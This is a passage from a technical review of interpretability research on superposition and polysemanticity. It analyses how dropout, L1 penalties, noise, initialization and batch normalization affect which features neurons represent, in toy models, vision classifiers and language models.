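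Bereska and colleagues trained networks with a single hidden layer of 16 to 128 ReLU neurons at dropout rates from 0 to 0.9 in steps of 0.1. They used five random seeds per configuration and three SAEs for each.

The number of effective features fell steadily, by up to 50%, as the dropout rate rose, and accuracy also fell. Narrow networks lost features sharply, while wide ones were less sensitive.

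Bereska and colleagues found that dropout lowered their measure of superposition, though they note that one might expect redundancy to raise it. They propose that dropout forces each feature to occupy several neurons, which leaves capacity for fewer features, so the network drops the least essential ones. They call this and the other applications in that part of their paper preliminary and exploratory.

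The dependence on width fits this explanation. Four ReLU neurons can compute the parity of four bits, because the answer alternates as the number of 1s goes from 0 to 4 and each neuron can add one change in slope. Twelve neurons can therefore solve all three tasks, if the inputs that indicate the task switch off the neurons for the other two. That leaves only four spare neurons in a layer of 16, whereas a layer of 128 has room for ten copies of all twelve. Trained networks may well use a different solution, but a narrow layer would still have less room for copies.

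The coding formulas don't explain why these networks would need copies, since the networks have only one dropout layer. One reason is that parity depends on every bit, so losing one neuron can spoil the answer. If a task relies on four neurons without copies and the dropout rate is 0.2, all four survive on only 41% of training steps.

Bereska and colleagues then rely on Scherlis and colleagues, who worked out how a network should divide limited capacity among features. At the optimum, a little more capacity would reduce the loss by the same amount for every partly represented feature. That amount is a threshold, and features for which the reduction would be smaller get no capacity. If redundancy leaves less capacity available, the threshold should rise and more features should fall below it.

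A feature can spread across many neurons without taking up more than one dimension. For example, 12 neurons can hold 12 features at right angles, with every feature using every neuron. If dropout removes one of those neurons, the other 11 can't separate all 12 features when they are active together. Protecting features from dropout therefore requires spare dimensions as well as spreading. If the 12-neuron layer has to keep such features separable after losing half its neurons, it can hold only six.

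A network might also drop features without making copies. In *On Dropout and Nuclear Norm Regularization*, Mianjy and Arora (2019) showed that dropout's effect in deep networks without nonlinearities is closely related to penalizing the square of the nuclear norm. The nuclear norm is the sum of the strengths of the separate directions the network transmits, and penalizing it pushes weak directions to exactly zero, as an L1 penalty does with weak weights. A falling feature count is therefore not evidence of redundancy by itself, and Bereska and colleagues didn't measure redundancy separately.

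### Did the networks just learn less?

Because accuracy fell along with the number of features, the networks with dropout may simply have learned less of the task. A network that solved two of the three tasks and guessed on the third would be right about 83% of the time and need about a third fewer features. Under this explanation, narrow networks would also be affected most, since they have the least capacity to learn a hard task with neurons missing.

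Comparing networks at equal accuracy would separate the two explanations. The cleanest comparison would include only networks that solve all three tasks when tested without dropout. If those trained with more dropout still had fewer effective features, incomplete learning couldn't be the reason. At dropout rates where no network solves all three tasks, a researcher could train another network without dropout and stop when it matched the dropout network's accuracy on each task. The hackathon project did something similar with its toy autoencoders.

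Deleting neurons from the trained networks would also help, because features copied across neurons should survive the deletions. *Redundant representations help generalization in wide neural networks* (2021) found groups of redundant neurons in wide networks trained with weight decay, but only after the networks had fitted their training data perfectly. If the same is true under dropout, a network that failed to learn its task should show little redundancy. Such a test also has to keep weight decay fixed, since the 2021 result means that redundancy can arise without dropout.

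If dropout makes activations smaller, the SAE could cause some of the measured drop. Its sparsity penalty has a fixed strength, so halving all the activations has the same effect as doubling the penalty, and Bereska and colleagues found that very strong penalties suppress features. Rescaling each layer's activations to the same size before fitting the SAE would prevent this distortion.

### Fewer features on busier neurons

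Both accounts could be right, with dropout making networks spread features over shared neurons and also reducing how many features they hold. For example, suppose a layer of 12 neurons holds 12 features without dropout, each on its own neuron. With dropout, it might hold six features, each on four neurons. If the features are spread evenly, every neuron then serves two of them.

One way to arrange this is to divide the neurons into three groups of four, with two features, x and y, in each group. The four neurons in a group carry x + y, x + 2y, x + 3y and x + 4y, and any two of them are enough to recover both features. The table compares this code with the original and with one that gives each feature two neurons of its own. The last two columns give the average number of features that a decoder could recover at D = 0.2 if it knew which neurons were missing and every layer restored the full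 code.

| Code | Features held | Neurons per feature | Polysemantic neurons | Recovered after one dropout layer | Recovered after five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One neuron each | 12 | 1 | 0 | 9.6 | 3.9 |
| Two private neurons each | 6 | 2 | 0 | 5.8 | 4.9 |
| Four shared neurons each | 6 | 4 | 12 | 5.8 | 5.2 |

Replacing 12 single-neuron features with six shared ones makes every neuron polysemantic. If the features are equally active and an SAE finds them all, the number of effective features per neuron falls from 1 to 0.5. The layer isn't in superposition before or after the change, because it never has more features than neurons. The same may be true of the wide parity networks, which had up to 128 neurons for a task with 15 inputs.

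The private copies also halve the feature count, but leave every neuron with one feature. Bereska and colleagues' result is therefore compatible with dropout producing more polysemantic neurons, but isn't evidence that it does.

Marshall and Kirchner's theory would predict the lower feature count that Bereska and colleagues found under dropout, at least for a layer that was nearly full to begin with. Bereska and colleagues, however, present their finding as the opposite of what one might expect from Marshall and Kirchner. Marshall and Kirchner distinguish codes that reuse neurons redundantly from codes that use superposition to pack in more features. Their diagram of dropout shows the redundant code recovering, while dropout corrupts both the superposition code and the code with one neuron per feature. They also state that robust encoding reduces capacity.

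*Synergistic information supports modality integration and flexible learning in neural networks* (2022) trained small networks to compute logic gates at dropout rates of 0, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5. It divided the information in the hidden layer into unique information, which only one neuron carries; redundant information, which several neurons each carry; and synergistic information, which is available only from several neurons together. Dropout removed input information that was irrelevant to the task and made the important information more redundant. Bereska and colleagues propose this same combination of effects, but the networks in these experiments were very small, and the measurements describe how neurons share information about the task rather than how many unrelated features each neuron responds to.

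## Polysemanticity that arises by chance when there are enough neurons

A neuron can also end up representing two unrelated features when sharing it doesn't benefit the network. Training amplifies small differences in the random starting weights, so two features that both start out strongest on the same neuron may both stay there. Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues (2023) named this effect in *Incidental polysemanticity* and showed that it can happen in a layer with more neurons than features.

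### Three forces on each feature

Their network is the toy autoencoder without biases, x' = ReLU(WᵀWx), and with at least as many neurons as features (m ≥ n), so every feature could have a neuron to itself. Each training input has exactly one active feature, at strength 1. Training minimizes the squared error plus an L1 penalty of strength λ on the hidden activations. When only feature i is active, those activations are the entries of Wᵢ, so the total loss is

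L = Σᵢ [(1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²)² + Σ_{j≠i} ReLU(Wᵢ·Wⱼ)² + λ‖Wᵢ‖₁]

where ‖Wᵢ‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries. Leaving out constant factors, gradient descent changes Wᵢ at the rate

dWᵢ/dt = (1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²)Wᵢ − Σ_{j≠i} ReLU(Wᵢ·Wⱼ)Wⱼ − λ sign(Wᵢ)

The first term is the benefit of representing the feature, which lengthens Wᵢ until its length is 1. The second is interference, which pushes Wᵢ away from any feature with a positive overlap. Negative overlaps have no effect, because the ReLU on the output removes them. The third is the L1 penalty, which pulls Wᵢ towards zero at a constant rate.

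The starting weights are independent Gaussians with a standard deviation of about 1/√m, so each Wᵢ starts with a length near 1, spread thinly over all the neurons. Lecomte and colleagues argue that interference matters little at this stage if m is at least n, because random directions overlap only slightly and training quickly shrinks the positive overlaps. The benefit and the penalty then determine where each feature ends up.

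### One neuron wins each feature

Without interference, the size of feature i's weight on neuron k changes at the rate

(1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²)(|Wᵢₖ| − θ), with θ = λ/(1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²)

Weights larger than the threshold θ grow and smaller ones shrink. Suppose a feature has weights of 0.75 and 0.65 on two neurons, and λ is 0.01. The squared length of its weight vector is 0.985, so θ is about 0.67. The first weight grows and the second shrinks, although they started out nearly equal.

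The threshold rises during training. Because the length of Wᵢ changes slowly, Lecomte and colleagues estimate that 1 − ‖Wᵢ‖² stays close to λ‖Wᵢ‖₁/‖Wᵢ‖². Substituting this into the formula for θ gives a threshold of ‖Wᵢ‖²/‖Wᵢ‖₁. This is the average size of the remaining weights, with larger weights counting for more, so some of them are always below it. As those weights disappear, the average rises and more weights fall below it, until only one is left.

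The competition between neurons to carry a feature takes time on the order of 1/λ, where λ is the strength of the penalty. After an initial period with little change, the number of neurons that still carry the feature falls roughly as 1/(λt)². Lecomte and colleagues simulated a case with 100,000 neurons and λ = 0.00001, for which the formula gives about 10,000 remaining neurons at time 1,000, about 100 at time 10,000 and one at time 100,000. A weaker penalty slows the competition but doesn't stop it. It doesn't change the winner either, as long as interference stays negligible, because a smaller weight never overtakes a larger one under the rate equation.

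### Two features on the same neuron

Interference returns when two features have large weights on the same neuron. If the weights have the same sign, each feature leaks into the other's output, so training shrinks both weights. With weights of 0.8 and 0.6, interference shrinks the first at a rate of 0.8 × 0.6² ≈ 0.29 and the second at 0.6 × 0.8² ≈ 0.38. Training generally drives the smaller weight toward zero, and another neuron can then come to represent that feature.

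If the weights have opposite signs, each feature pushes the other's output below zero, and the ReLU sets it to zero. Lecomte and colleagues call this a benign collision. Neither the error nor the L1 penalty is higher than it would be if each feature had its own neuron, so separating the two features would not reduce the training loss.

To estimate how often this happens, they assume that each feature's strongest neuron is random. Any two features have the same strongest neuron with probability 1/m, and their weights have opposite signs half the time. With n(n − 1)/2 pairs of features, the expected number of polysemantic neurons is

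n(n − 1)/(4m) ≈ n²/(4m)

For 256 features this gives the following values.

| Neurons | Expected polysemantic neurons | Features that share a neuron |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 64 | 50% |
| 1,024 | 16 | 12% |
| 4,096 | 4 | 3% |
| 16,384 | 1 | 0.8% |

Lecomte and colleagues trained networks with n = 256 features and between m = 256 and m = 4,096 neurons. The number of polysemantic neurons was proportional to n²/m, as predicted, and the predicted factor of 1/4 was also fairly accurate.

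It's surprising that the formula works even with 256 neurons, because it treats each pair separately and collisions are common in such a narrow layer. If every feature stayed on its initial neuron, only about 40 neurons would have features of both signs. But when features of the same sign collide on a neuron, only one stays and the others move to other neurons. Each neuron has room for one positive and one negative feature, so 256 neurons offer 512 places. If the 256 features end up in random places, each place is filled with probability 1/2, and both places on a neuron are filled with probability 1/4. This gives 64 polysemantic neurons, the same number as the formula. Another 64 neurons hold no features, so the sharing can't be due to a shortage of neurons.

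Removing the last of these polysemantic neurons takes a very wide layer. Their expected number doesn't fall to one until m reaches n²/4, which for 256 features means 64 neurons per feature. Far fewer neurons are enough to make sharing uncommon. A given feature shares its neuron with probability of about n/(2m), so with ten neurons per feature, only about 5% of features would share.

These layers never hold more features than neurons, so they aren't in superposition if the term requires a shortage of neurons. Shi and colleagues adopt a definition without that requirement. Under it, two features with opposite signs on one neuron are in superposition when the decoder has a ReLU. Each has a capacity of 1/2, the same as a feature in an opposite pair in a layer with more features than neurons. A researcher therefore can't tell from capacity whether two features share a dimension by chance or because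 the layer has too few neurons.

*Incidental polysemanticity* proposes separating two features that share a neuron by chance after training by duplicating the neuron, halving the outgoing weights of both copies, adding a little noise to their incoming weights, and continuing training. The hope is that each copy will come to represent one feature. If the noise independently determines which copy represents each feature, both features would end up in the same copy half the time, so the procedure would need several rounds. Lecomte and colleagues did not report testing this idea.

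### Light-tailed noise instead of a penalty

*What Causes Polysemanticity?* (Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues, 2024) describes noise in the neurons as a second cause of incidental polysemanticity. Gaussian noise of equal strength in every neuron can't concentrate features on single neurons as the L1 penalty does, but a short calculation shows which other kinds of noise can.

Suppose each hidden neuron receives independent noise ξₖ with variance σ². The resulting noise in feature i's output, Wᵢ·ξ, has the same variance however many neurons carry the feature at a given strength, but the shape of its distribution can differ. Let κ be the excess kurtosis of the noise in one neuron, which is its kurtosis minus the 3 of a Gaussian. For any weights w,

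excess kurtosis of w·ξ = κ Σwₖ⁴/(Σwₖ²)²

The fraction is 1 when a single neuron carries the feature and 1/k when k neurons carry it equally. Noise that is always +σ or −σ has κ = −2, the lowest possible value. The excess kurtosis stays at −2 if one neuron carries the feature, but is only −0.5 if the feature is spread equally across four, and the summed noise becomes closer to Gaussian as more neurons are added. Gaussian noise has κ = 0, so spreading the feature doesn't change its excess kurtosis.

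Light tails are useful because a ReLU with a negative bias blocks all noise below a fixed level. The table gives the expected squared error in the output of an inactive feature, in units of σ², when the feature's strength is 1 and the bias is −σ.

| Neurons that carry the feature equally | Noise of +σ or −σ | Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.075 |
| 2 | 0.043 | 0.075 |
| 4 | 0.063 | 0.075 |
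| Very many | 0.075 | 0.075 |

With two-valued noise, a feature on a single neuron has no error, because the noise never exceeds the bias. Heavy-tailed noise instead favors spreading the feature across neurons. If the noise is usually zero but equals +10σ or −10σ in 1% of cases, the error is 0.41 with the feature on one neuron and 0.32 with it spread across four.

This preference depends on the bias. With a threshold of exactly zero, the ReLU removes half the squared noise for any symmetric distribution, so the distribution's shape doesn't matter. The autoencoder in *Incidental polysemanticity* has no biases, but a negative overlap with the active feature lowers the output as a negative bias would. A positive overlap reverses the preference.

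Once light-tailed noise has concentrated each feature on one neuron, which features share a neuron is random, as it is with the L1 penalty. Without biases, noise gives sharing a small advantage. A feature with its own neuron has an error of σ²/2 whenever another feature is active. If it shares the neuron with a feature of the opposite sign, activating the other feature lowers the first feature's output by 1, so moderate noise can't raise that output above zero.

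### Features that occur together

Two features can share a neuron by sign only if they are never active together, because otherwise they cancel. A commenter on the 2023 post therefore argued that the result probably depended on the training data, in which every input had a single active feature. The commenter predicted that if features were active independently and often enough, polysemanticity would drop sharply, probably to zero after enough training.

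Lecomte agreed that the assumption mattered but considered it fairly realistic, because most pairs of unrelated features rarely occur together. He expected the winner-take-all competition to dominate in most cases and agreed that someone should measure the effect. The commenter found this plausible but still wanted someone to vary how often features occur together.

A rough calculation suggests that the answer depends on how often features are active relative to the strength of the penalty. Suppose two features share a neuron with opposite signs, and each is active independently in a fraction q of inputs, at strength 1. Their cancellation adds an expected error of 2q². Giving one of them a small weight w on an idle neuron reduces this error by about 2q²w² but adds about λqw to the L1 penalty. For small w the added penalty is larger, so training shrinks any weight below λ/(4q) back to zero.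 Once a pair has settled on a neuron, longer training won't separate it, contrary to the commenter's prediction, but a small perturbation might. With λ = 0.001 and q = 0.01, a weight just above 0.025 on an idle neuron would be enough.

Co-occurrence has more influence earlier, when both features still have weights on many neurons. It pushes the features apart with a strength proportional to q, while the penalty completes the competition at a speed proportional to λ. Most opposite-sign pairs should therefore separate if q is much larger than λ and survive if q is much smaller. Lecomte's expectation would hold for rare features under a strong penalty, and the commenter's for common features under a weak one.

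No published test seems to have varied co-occurrence in this autoencoder yet. The closest theoretical work concerns sparse autoencoders (SAEs), where co-occurrence has the opposite effect. *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (2026) traces polysemanticity to features that are often active together, whether or not they are positively correlated. Two features can often be active together without being correlated, just because both are common.

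The two results are compatible because they involve different kinds of sharing. A pair of features with opposite signs fails when both are active. An SAE has to reconstruct activations accurately with few active units, and a unit that represents two features reduces the number of active units needed precisely when both features are active. A test of co-occurrence would need to record which kind of sharing it finds, because more co-occurrence could reduce one while increasing the other.

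### Steering training away from mixed neurons

*Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger, 2022) had already studied a network in which features do occur together. A fixed random matrix compressed 512 features into 64 inputs, and a layer of ReLU neurons, usually 1,024, had to recover the original features. Each feature was active with probability 1/64, so an average of eight were active at once.

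Hidden ReLU neurons can't produce negative activations, so two features can't share a neuron by having opposite signs. Any polysemanticity in this layer must therefore come from something other than benign collisions. The networks all reached the same loss but still differed widely in how many neurons responded to a single feature.

These runs differed mainly in learning rate, the size of the training steps. Low rates produced many polysemantic neurons. At the highest rate, 503 of the 512 features had exactly one neuron that responded only to that feature, and another five had two each. The remaining four had neurons that were close to monosemantic. Jermyn and colleagues tentatively believe that the runs reached separate minima of the loss rather than points on one connected path, because the networks changed little after the loss levelled off.

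Neurons that responded to one feature had negative biases, and strongly mixed neurons had positive ones. The 512 features overlap heavily in the 64 inputs, so a neuron that responds to one feature also picks up traces of the others. A negative bias filters out these traces, much as it filters out noise.

Jermyn and colleagues used this to steer training. They started all the biases near −1, which kept every neuron inactive. Inactive neurons have no gradient, so they applied weak weight decay to the biases alone, which slowly raised the biases until neurons began to activate. They turned the decay off for the second half of training so that it wouldn't affect the final minimum. With this method, even very low learning rates produced mostly single-feature neurons, and the loss was about the same.

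Starting with negative biases changes which solution training reaches, while an L1 penalty changes which solution is best. Jermyn and colleagues found that the negative starting bias produced about as many single-feature neurons as the best L1 run, with a similar or slightly lower loss. Too strong an L1 penalty raised the reconstruction error, and too weak a penalty left more mixed neurons. The bias method's decay rate also needs tuning, because if the decay is too fast, the biases rise before the neurons have specialized.

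Networks that started with negative biases had a slightly lower loss than those that started near zero when there were more neurons than features, but a slightly higher loss with 256 to 512 neurons. This is what one would expect if sharing neurons between features helps a network cope with a shortage of neurons. Single-feature neurons also became rarer as features became more frequent, and almost none remained by the time about 128 features (twice the number of inputs) were active at once.

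Some polysemantic neurons remained after every attempt to remove them. With 64 inputs, each network that started with negative biases had exactly 65 neurons with positive biases, and these were the polysemantic ones. There were 33 with 32 inputs and 130 with 128. Jermyn and colleagues worked out that these neurons together compute a linear correction that adjusts the network's confidence in its outputs. They are polysemantic because the correction involves most features at once. A better starting point removed most of the other polysemantic neurons but left these in place, which suggests that only the others arose by chance during training.

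Jermyn and colleagues' scoring method somewhat exaggerates the difference. They activated each feature alone at strength 1, divided the neuron's largest response by the sum of all its responses, and counted the neuron as monosemantic if the result was above 0.999. A neuron with input weights of 1, 0.2 and 0.2 for three features scores 0.71 with no bias and 1 with a bias of −0.2. The bias silences the neuron when either weak feature is active alone, but when both are active, their combined input of 0.4 exceeds the bias and the neuron responds. An average input has eight active features, so some neurons that pass this test could still give mixed responses in use.

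In a second task, the network had to compute the absolute difference between two sets of features, and more monosemantic solutions had a lower loss. To reach them reliably, the network needed a higher learning rate or slower decay of the biases in addition to a negative starting bias, perhaps because the task takes longer to learn. Settings that work for one task may therefore need retuning for another.

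### L1 against L2

The commenter on the 2023 post also asked why the autoencoder needed an L1 penalty. The commenter argued that benign collisions would not increase the loss without it, so removing it should leave every neuron even more mixed. Lecomte agreed that nearly every neuron would then have a nonzero weight for every feature, but replied that single neurons would have no special meaning because the layer would be free to rotate. In reply to another commenter, Lecomte reported that the trained weights were all 0 or close to ±1, so the features had aligned completely with neurons.

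An L2 penalty also leaves the layer free to rotate. With 256 features and 4,096 neurons, almost all of this autoencoder's neurons would therefore be polysemantic under L2. Only about four are polysemantic under L1, even though L1 is the setting in which incidental polysemanticity appears.

L1 has little effect on the total squared overlap between features, but it concentrates that overlap in a few pairs. At the start, about half of the 32,640 pairs of features overlap negatively, with an average squared overlap of 1/4,096, so their total is about 4. If training without L1 removes the positive overlaps and leaves the negative ones roughly as they were, the total stays near 4. With L1, four pairs have an overlap of −1 and the others have none, which also adds up to 4.

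In a blog post that was not peer reviewed, one independent author compared L1 and L2 penalties on the weights of a small network and reported less polysemanticity with L2. The network had 8 input features, hidden layers of 12 neurons, and 8 outputs that depended on combinations of features. The features came in three groups, and those in the same group were often active together. The author trained each version with 10 random seeds and fitted an SAE with 16 units to the activations. The author then calculated an interference score from the overlaps between the SAE's directions, giving more weight to important features.

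The headline result was a 17.9% drop in this score with the L2 penalty, but that comparison doesn't isolate the penalty's effect because it also replaced ReLU with GELU, a smoother activation function. Of the eight versions tested, only one pair differs in the penalty alone. Other pairs isolate the effects of orthogonal initialization, which starts the weight vectors at right angles, and of replacing light-tailed noise with heavy-tailed noise.

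| Change | Everything else | Interference score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 to L2 | Random start, heavy-tailed noise, ReLU | 9.11 to 8.35 | −8% |
| Random to orthogonal start | Light-tailed noise, L1, ReLU | 8.70 to 8.11 | −7% |
| Random to orthogonal start | Heavy-tailed noise, L1, ReLU | 9.11 to 8.30 | −9% |
| Random to orthogonal start | Light-tailed noise, L2, GELU | 7.14 to 6.49 | −9% |
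| Light-tailed to heavy-tailed noise | Random start, L1, ReLU | 8.70 to 9.11 | +5% |
| Light-tailed to heavy-tailed noise | Orthogonal start, L1, ReLU | 8.11 to 8.30 | +2% |
| Light-tailed to heavy-tailed noise | Orthogonal start, L2, GELU | 6.49 to 6.37 | −2% |

The penalty alone lowered the score by about 8%, less than half of the headline figure, and this drop may be due to chance. In the baseline version, the score had a standard deviation of 1.45 across seeds. If the two versions in the clean comparison varied as much, the 0.76 difference between their 10-seed averages would be only about 1.2 times its standard error.

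Orthogonal initialization lowered the score in all three comparisons, though each drop was again small relative to the variation between seeds. It would also do little to prevent benign collisions, because two weight vectors in a wide layer can be at right angles and still have their largest entries on the same neuron, with opposite signs. Heavy-tailed noise had no consistent effect.

A larger problem is that the score doesn't measure polysemanticity in neurons. It depends on the angles between SAE directions, which stay the same if the whole layer rotates, so it can't show whether features align with neurons. It therefore can't test the theory of Lecomte and colleagues, although the author presents the L1 result as support for it. Networks trained with L2 also had a much lower task error than those trained with L1 (0.003 against 0.013 in the clean comparison), so the two groups hadn't learned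 the task equally well.

The SAEs may have worked too poorly for the score to mean much. Their directions had average absolute cosines between 0.25 and 0.31, close to the average of about 0.24 for random directions in 12 dimensions. The author normalized the activations before fitting the SAEs. If the reported reconstruction errors refer to those normalized values, an SAE that always output zero would have an error of about 1. The average error was 0.93 for the L1 baseline and 1.44 for the L2 network with GELU. The SAEs in the main comparison would then have captured almost nothing of the L1 baseline's activations and done worse than an output of zero on the L2 network.

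## Dropout and random initialization in trained vision and language models

Outside toy models, researchers have to test for superposition and polysemanticity indirectly. They check whether neurons match human concepts, delete neurons to see what breaks, or try to edit a fact the network has stored. Few of these studies compare networks that differ only in dropout or in their random starting weights. In vision, the main comparisons date from 2017 and 2018 and used networks that are now obsolete.

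### Concept detectors in an image classifier

*Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) provides the most direct comparison. It trained several versions of AlexNet, a 2012 network design, to recognize 205 kinds of scene. One version had no dropout, and another added batch normalization, which rescales each neuron's activations to a standard mean and variance during training. Three more were the standard version retrained from different random initial weights.

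Bau and colleagues scored the neurons in the last convolutional layer against 1,197 concepts, using images with human labels for objects, parts, scenes, textures and materials, and automatic labels for colours. For each neuron, they found the image regions that produced its strongest 0.5% of activations. They then divided the area where these regions overlapped a concept by the total area the two covered. If this ratio was above 0.04 for any concept, they counted the neuron as a detector for the concept it matched best.

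| Version | Accuracy | Detectors compared with the standard version |
|---|---|---|
| Three new random starts | About 50.0% each | Similar number |
| No dropout | 49.2% | More for textures, fewer for objects |
| Batch normalization | 50.5% | Clearly fewer |

They published the counts by concept type only as a chart, so the table gives directions of change instead of numbers. For scale, a longer paper on the method, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017), reports that human raters found 194 of the 256 neurons in this layer interpretable in a standard scene-trained AlexNet. The raters described 114 as responding to objects, 23 to textures, 21 to scenes, 16 to object parts, 12 to colours and 8 to materials.

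The shift from objects to textures is weak evidence about dropout, because only one network was trained without it and the automatic labels were least reliable for textures. Raters accepted the labels for 75% of the object neurons in this layer but only 39% of the texture neurons.

Dropout also acted only on the fully connected layers, which come after the layer that Bau and colleagues scored. It could affect the scored neurons only through gradients from those later layers. The toy results concern the layer where dropout happens, so this experiment doesn't test them. Dropout may explain the shift by making each later neuron more useful on its own, which would favour inputs that already represent objects over textures that the network still has to combine.

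The similar counts from different random starts don't rule out polysemanticity that arises by chance. In the autoencoder of Lecomte and colleagues, the starting weights determine which features share a neuron, but the expected number of shared neurons is the same for every start. A better test would record which concepts share a neuron in each network. If they share neurons by chance, the pairs should mostly differ between starts.

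Width had a larger effect. When Bau and colleagues removed the fully connected layers and tripled the last convolutional layer to 768 neurons, the network had detectors for many more concepts and nearly the same accuracy. Widening the layer further, to 1,024 or 2,048 neurons, added few new concepts. One would expect this if the original layer had too few neurons for the concepts it could represent. However, removing the fully connected layers also removed their dropout, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of width.

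### Why a concept score doesn't measure polysemanticity

The score depends on alignment with neurons. When Bau and colleagues applied a random rotation to the layer, the number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80%, although the rotated layer contained the same information. Zhou and colleagues then retrained the later layers of a similar network. Accuracy rose from 50.3% to 51.9% with the original layer and to 51.7% with a rotated one, so alignment made almost no difference to accuracy.

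A neuron can align well with one concept and still respond to others. The method gives each neuron only its best label, so a neuron that detects both dogs and cars counts as a detector for just one of them. Bau and colleagues show a neuron in another network, GoogLeNet, that responds to horses and dogs. Those two concepts are related, but the method would score an unrelated pair the same way.

The low threshold leaves plenty of room for such mixtures. Suppose a concept covers 1% of the total image area, and a neuron's strongest activations cover 0.5%. If a fraction f of those activations falls on the concept, the ratio is

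0.5f / (1.5 − 0.5f)

This exceeds 0.04 once f is above about 12%. A neuron could therefore pass even if almost 90% of its strongest activations were for something else. The method also ignores activations outside the top 0.5%, where a neuron may respond to other features.

Conversely, a neuron that responds to a single feature gets no label if that feature isn't among the 1,197 concepts. The number of distinct concepts is also a poor measure of superposition, because it misses any feature that the layer represents only as a mixture of neurons.

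### Deleting neurons from trained networks

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, deleted neurons instead of labelling them. They set randomly chosen neurons to zero, a few more at a time, and recorded how accuracy fell. A network that stores its information redundantly should lose accuracy more slowly.

They expected dropout to encourage only limited redundancy. Copying information onto several neurons protects it from dropout, but making more copies than the dropout rate requires has no further benefit. With two copies of each feature, for example, deleting 10% of the neurons at random erases about 1% of the features, while deleting half of the neurons erases 25%.

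To test this, they trained small networks on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, with dropout rates of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. Some networks learned the true labels and others had to memorize random ones. When neurons were deleted, all the networks lost little training accuracy until the share deleted reached the dropout rate used in training. Beyond that point, the networks that had memorized random labels lost accuracy much faster.

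The memorizing networks behaved much as Morcos and colleagues had expected. But among the networks trained on true labels, all three dropout rates gave similar robustness. If dropout were the main source of their redundancy, robustness should have increased with the rate. These networks may have had more neurons than such an easy task required, which would have made them redundant even without dropout. Morcos and colleagues do not describe a control without dropout.

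They did run that kind of control for batch normalization. In an 11-layer network trained on CIFAR-10, the dataset of small colour photographs, batch normalization consistently made accuracy more robust to deletion. It also made individual neurons less selective for a single class. They measured selectivity as

(μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

where μ_max is the neuron's average activation for the class that activates it most, and μ_rest is its average over the other classes. The result is 1 for a neuron that responds to only one class and 0 for one that responds equally to all ten.

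Together with the drop in concept detectors in *Network Dissection*, this suggests that batch normalization spreads information across neurons. Bau and colleagues suspect that it makes the layer easier to rotate during training because it "whitens" the activations. This explanation is incomplete, because full whitening would remove the correlations between neurons, while standard batch normalization only rescales each neuron separately.

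However, class selectivity is a poor guide to polysemanticity. Six of the ten CIFAR-10 classes are animals. A neuron that responds equally to all six, and only to them, might represent the single feature "animal", but its selectivity is only 0.29. A neuron that responds equally to frogs and trucks, and only to them, has a selectivity of 0.8, even though frogs and trucks are unrelated. Morcos and colleagues note that they didn't measure selectivity for features. They also compared class selectivity only with and without batch normalization, not with and without dropout.

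Selective neurons were also no more important than others. In the MNIST network, the rank correlation between a neuron's selectivity and the damage from deleting it was 0.095. In the CIFAR-10 network it was −0.43, so deleting the more selective neurons tended to do less harm.

### Language models pretrained with and without dropout

The closest language experiment is *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining* (2025). It pretrained BERT, which fills in missing words, on a 10-billion-token sample of web text with dropout rates of 0 and 0.1. It also pretrained two Pythia models, which predict the next token, with dropout rates of 0 and 0.3. The Pythia models had 160 million and 1.4 billion parameters and were trained on about 1.1 billion tokens, which is very little for a language model.

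Dropout made the models worse. In a further test on the larger Pythia model, averaged over three random seeds, a rate of 0.15 did less harm than 0.3, but both made learning slower and less stable than no dropout. This is unsurprising, because a model that sees each text only once has little chance to memorize its training data and so needs little protection against memorization.

The study also tested how dropout affects stored facts, with two conflicting expectations. Dropout might make a model's answers more consistent when a question is reworded, because the model can't rely on a particular combination of cues. Or it might lead the model to store the same fact several times in unrelated ways, which could make its answers less consistent. Storing several copies should also make a fact harder to change, because an edit could miss some of them.

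Two editing methods gave different results on BERT:

- MEND trains a small network to turn the gradient for a new fact into a change to the model's weights. Its edits succeeded more often in the model pretrained without dropout.
- ReFT leaves the weights alone and adjusts a few dimensions of the model's hidden activations while it runs. It worked about equally well in both models.

In both cases, the test was whether the edit still worked with phrasings that hadn't appeared during editing.

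The MEND result is consistent with dropout creating extra copies, but it could also arise if dropout just made the model worse. A model that has learned less about paraphrases may apply an edit to fewer of them. Extra copies also wouldn't necessarily make MEND fail, since the gradient reaches every copy that affects the answer.

The ReFT result doesn't rule out extra copies. ReFT changed activations at four depths in the model. If the copies are in earlier layers, a change in a later layer can override all of them at once, however many there are.

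Editing is therefore an indirect test of redundancy, and it does not measure polysemanticity, because copies of a fact can be stored on dedicated or shared neurons. A researcher could measure redundancy more directly by matching the two models on how many facts they know, deleting random neurons from both, and counting how many facts each one loses.

### Models compensate for deletions without dropout

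Deletion experiments on language models have mostly targeted larger parts, such as attention heads, which move information between positions in the text. In an early study of GPT-2 Small, Wang and colleagues found backup heads that took over when other heads were removed, and suggested that dropout had caused these backups to form.

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found similar compensation in a 7-billion-parameter model trained without dropout. They gave it 1,209 prompts that each called for a fact, such as which sport a certain athlete plays. For each prompt, they replaced the output of one attention layer with its output from a different prompt, then measured the score of the token the model had originally favoured. When the replaced layer was in the middle of the model, changes in later layers made up for about 70% of the score the replacement had removed.

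Dropout is therefore not necessary for compensation, though it might still increase it. McGrath and colleagues could not test this because they had no matching model trained with dropout. They speculate that training might sometimes break parts of a network by accident, which would favor robustness in the same way as dropout.

Compensation can occur without redundancy. Some of it came from later attention layers that contributed more after the deletion, as a backup would, but much of it came from MLP layers that normally lower the favoured token's score. Suppose an attention layer raises that score by 2, and a later MLP layer lowers it by 1 in response. If a researcher deletes the attention layer's contribution, the MLP layer no longer lowers the score, so the score falls by 1 instead of 2, even though no other part of the network held a copy of the information. At layer 23 of 32, this effect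 accounted for nearly all the compensation.

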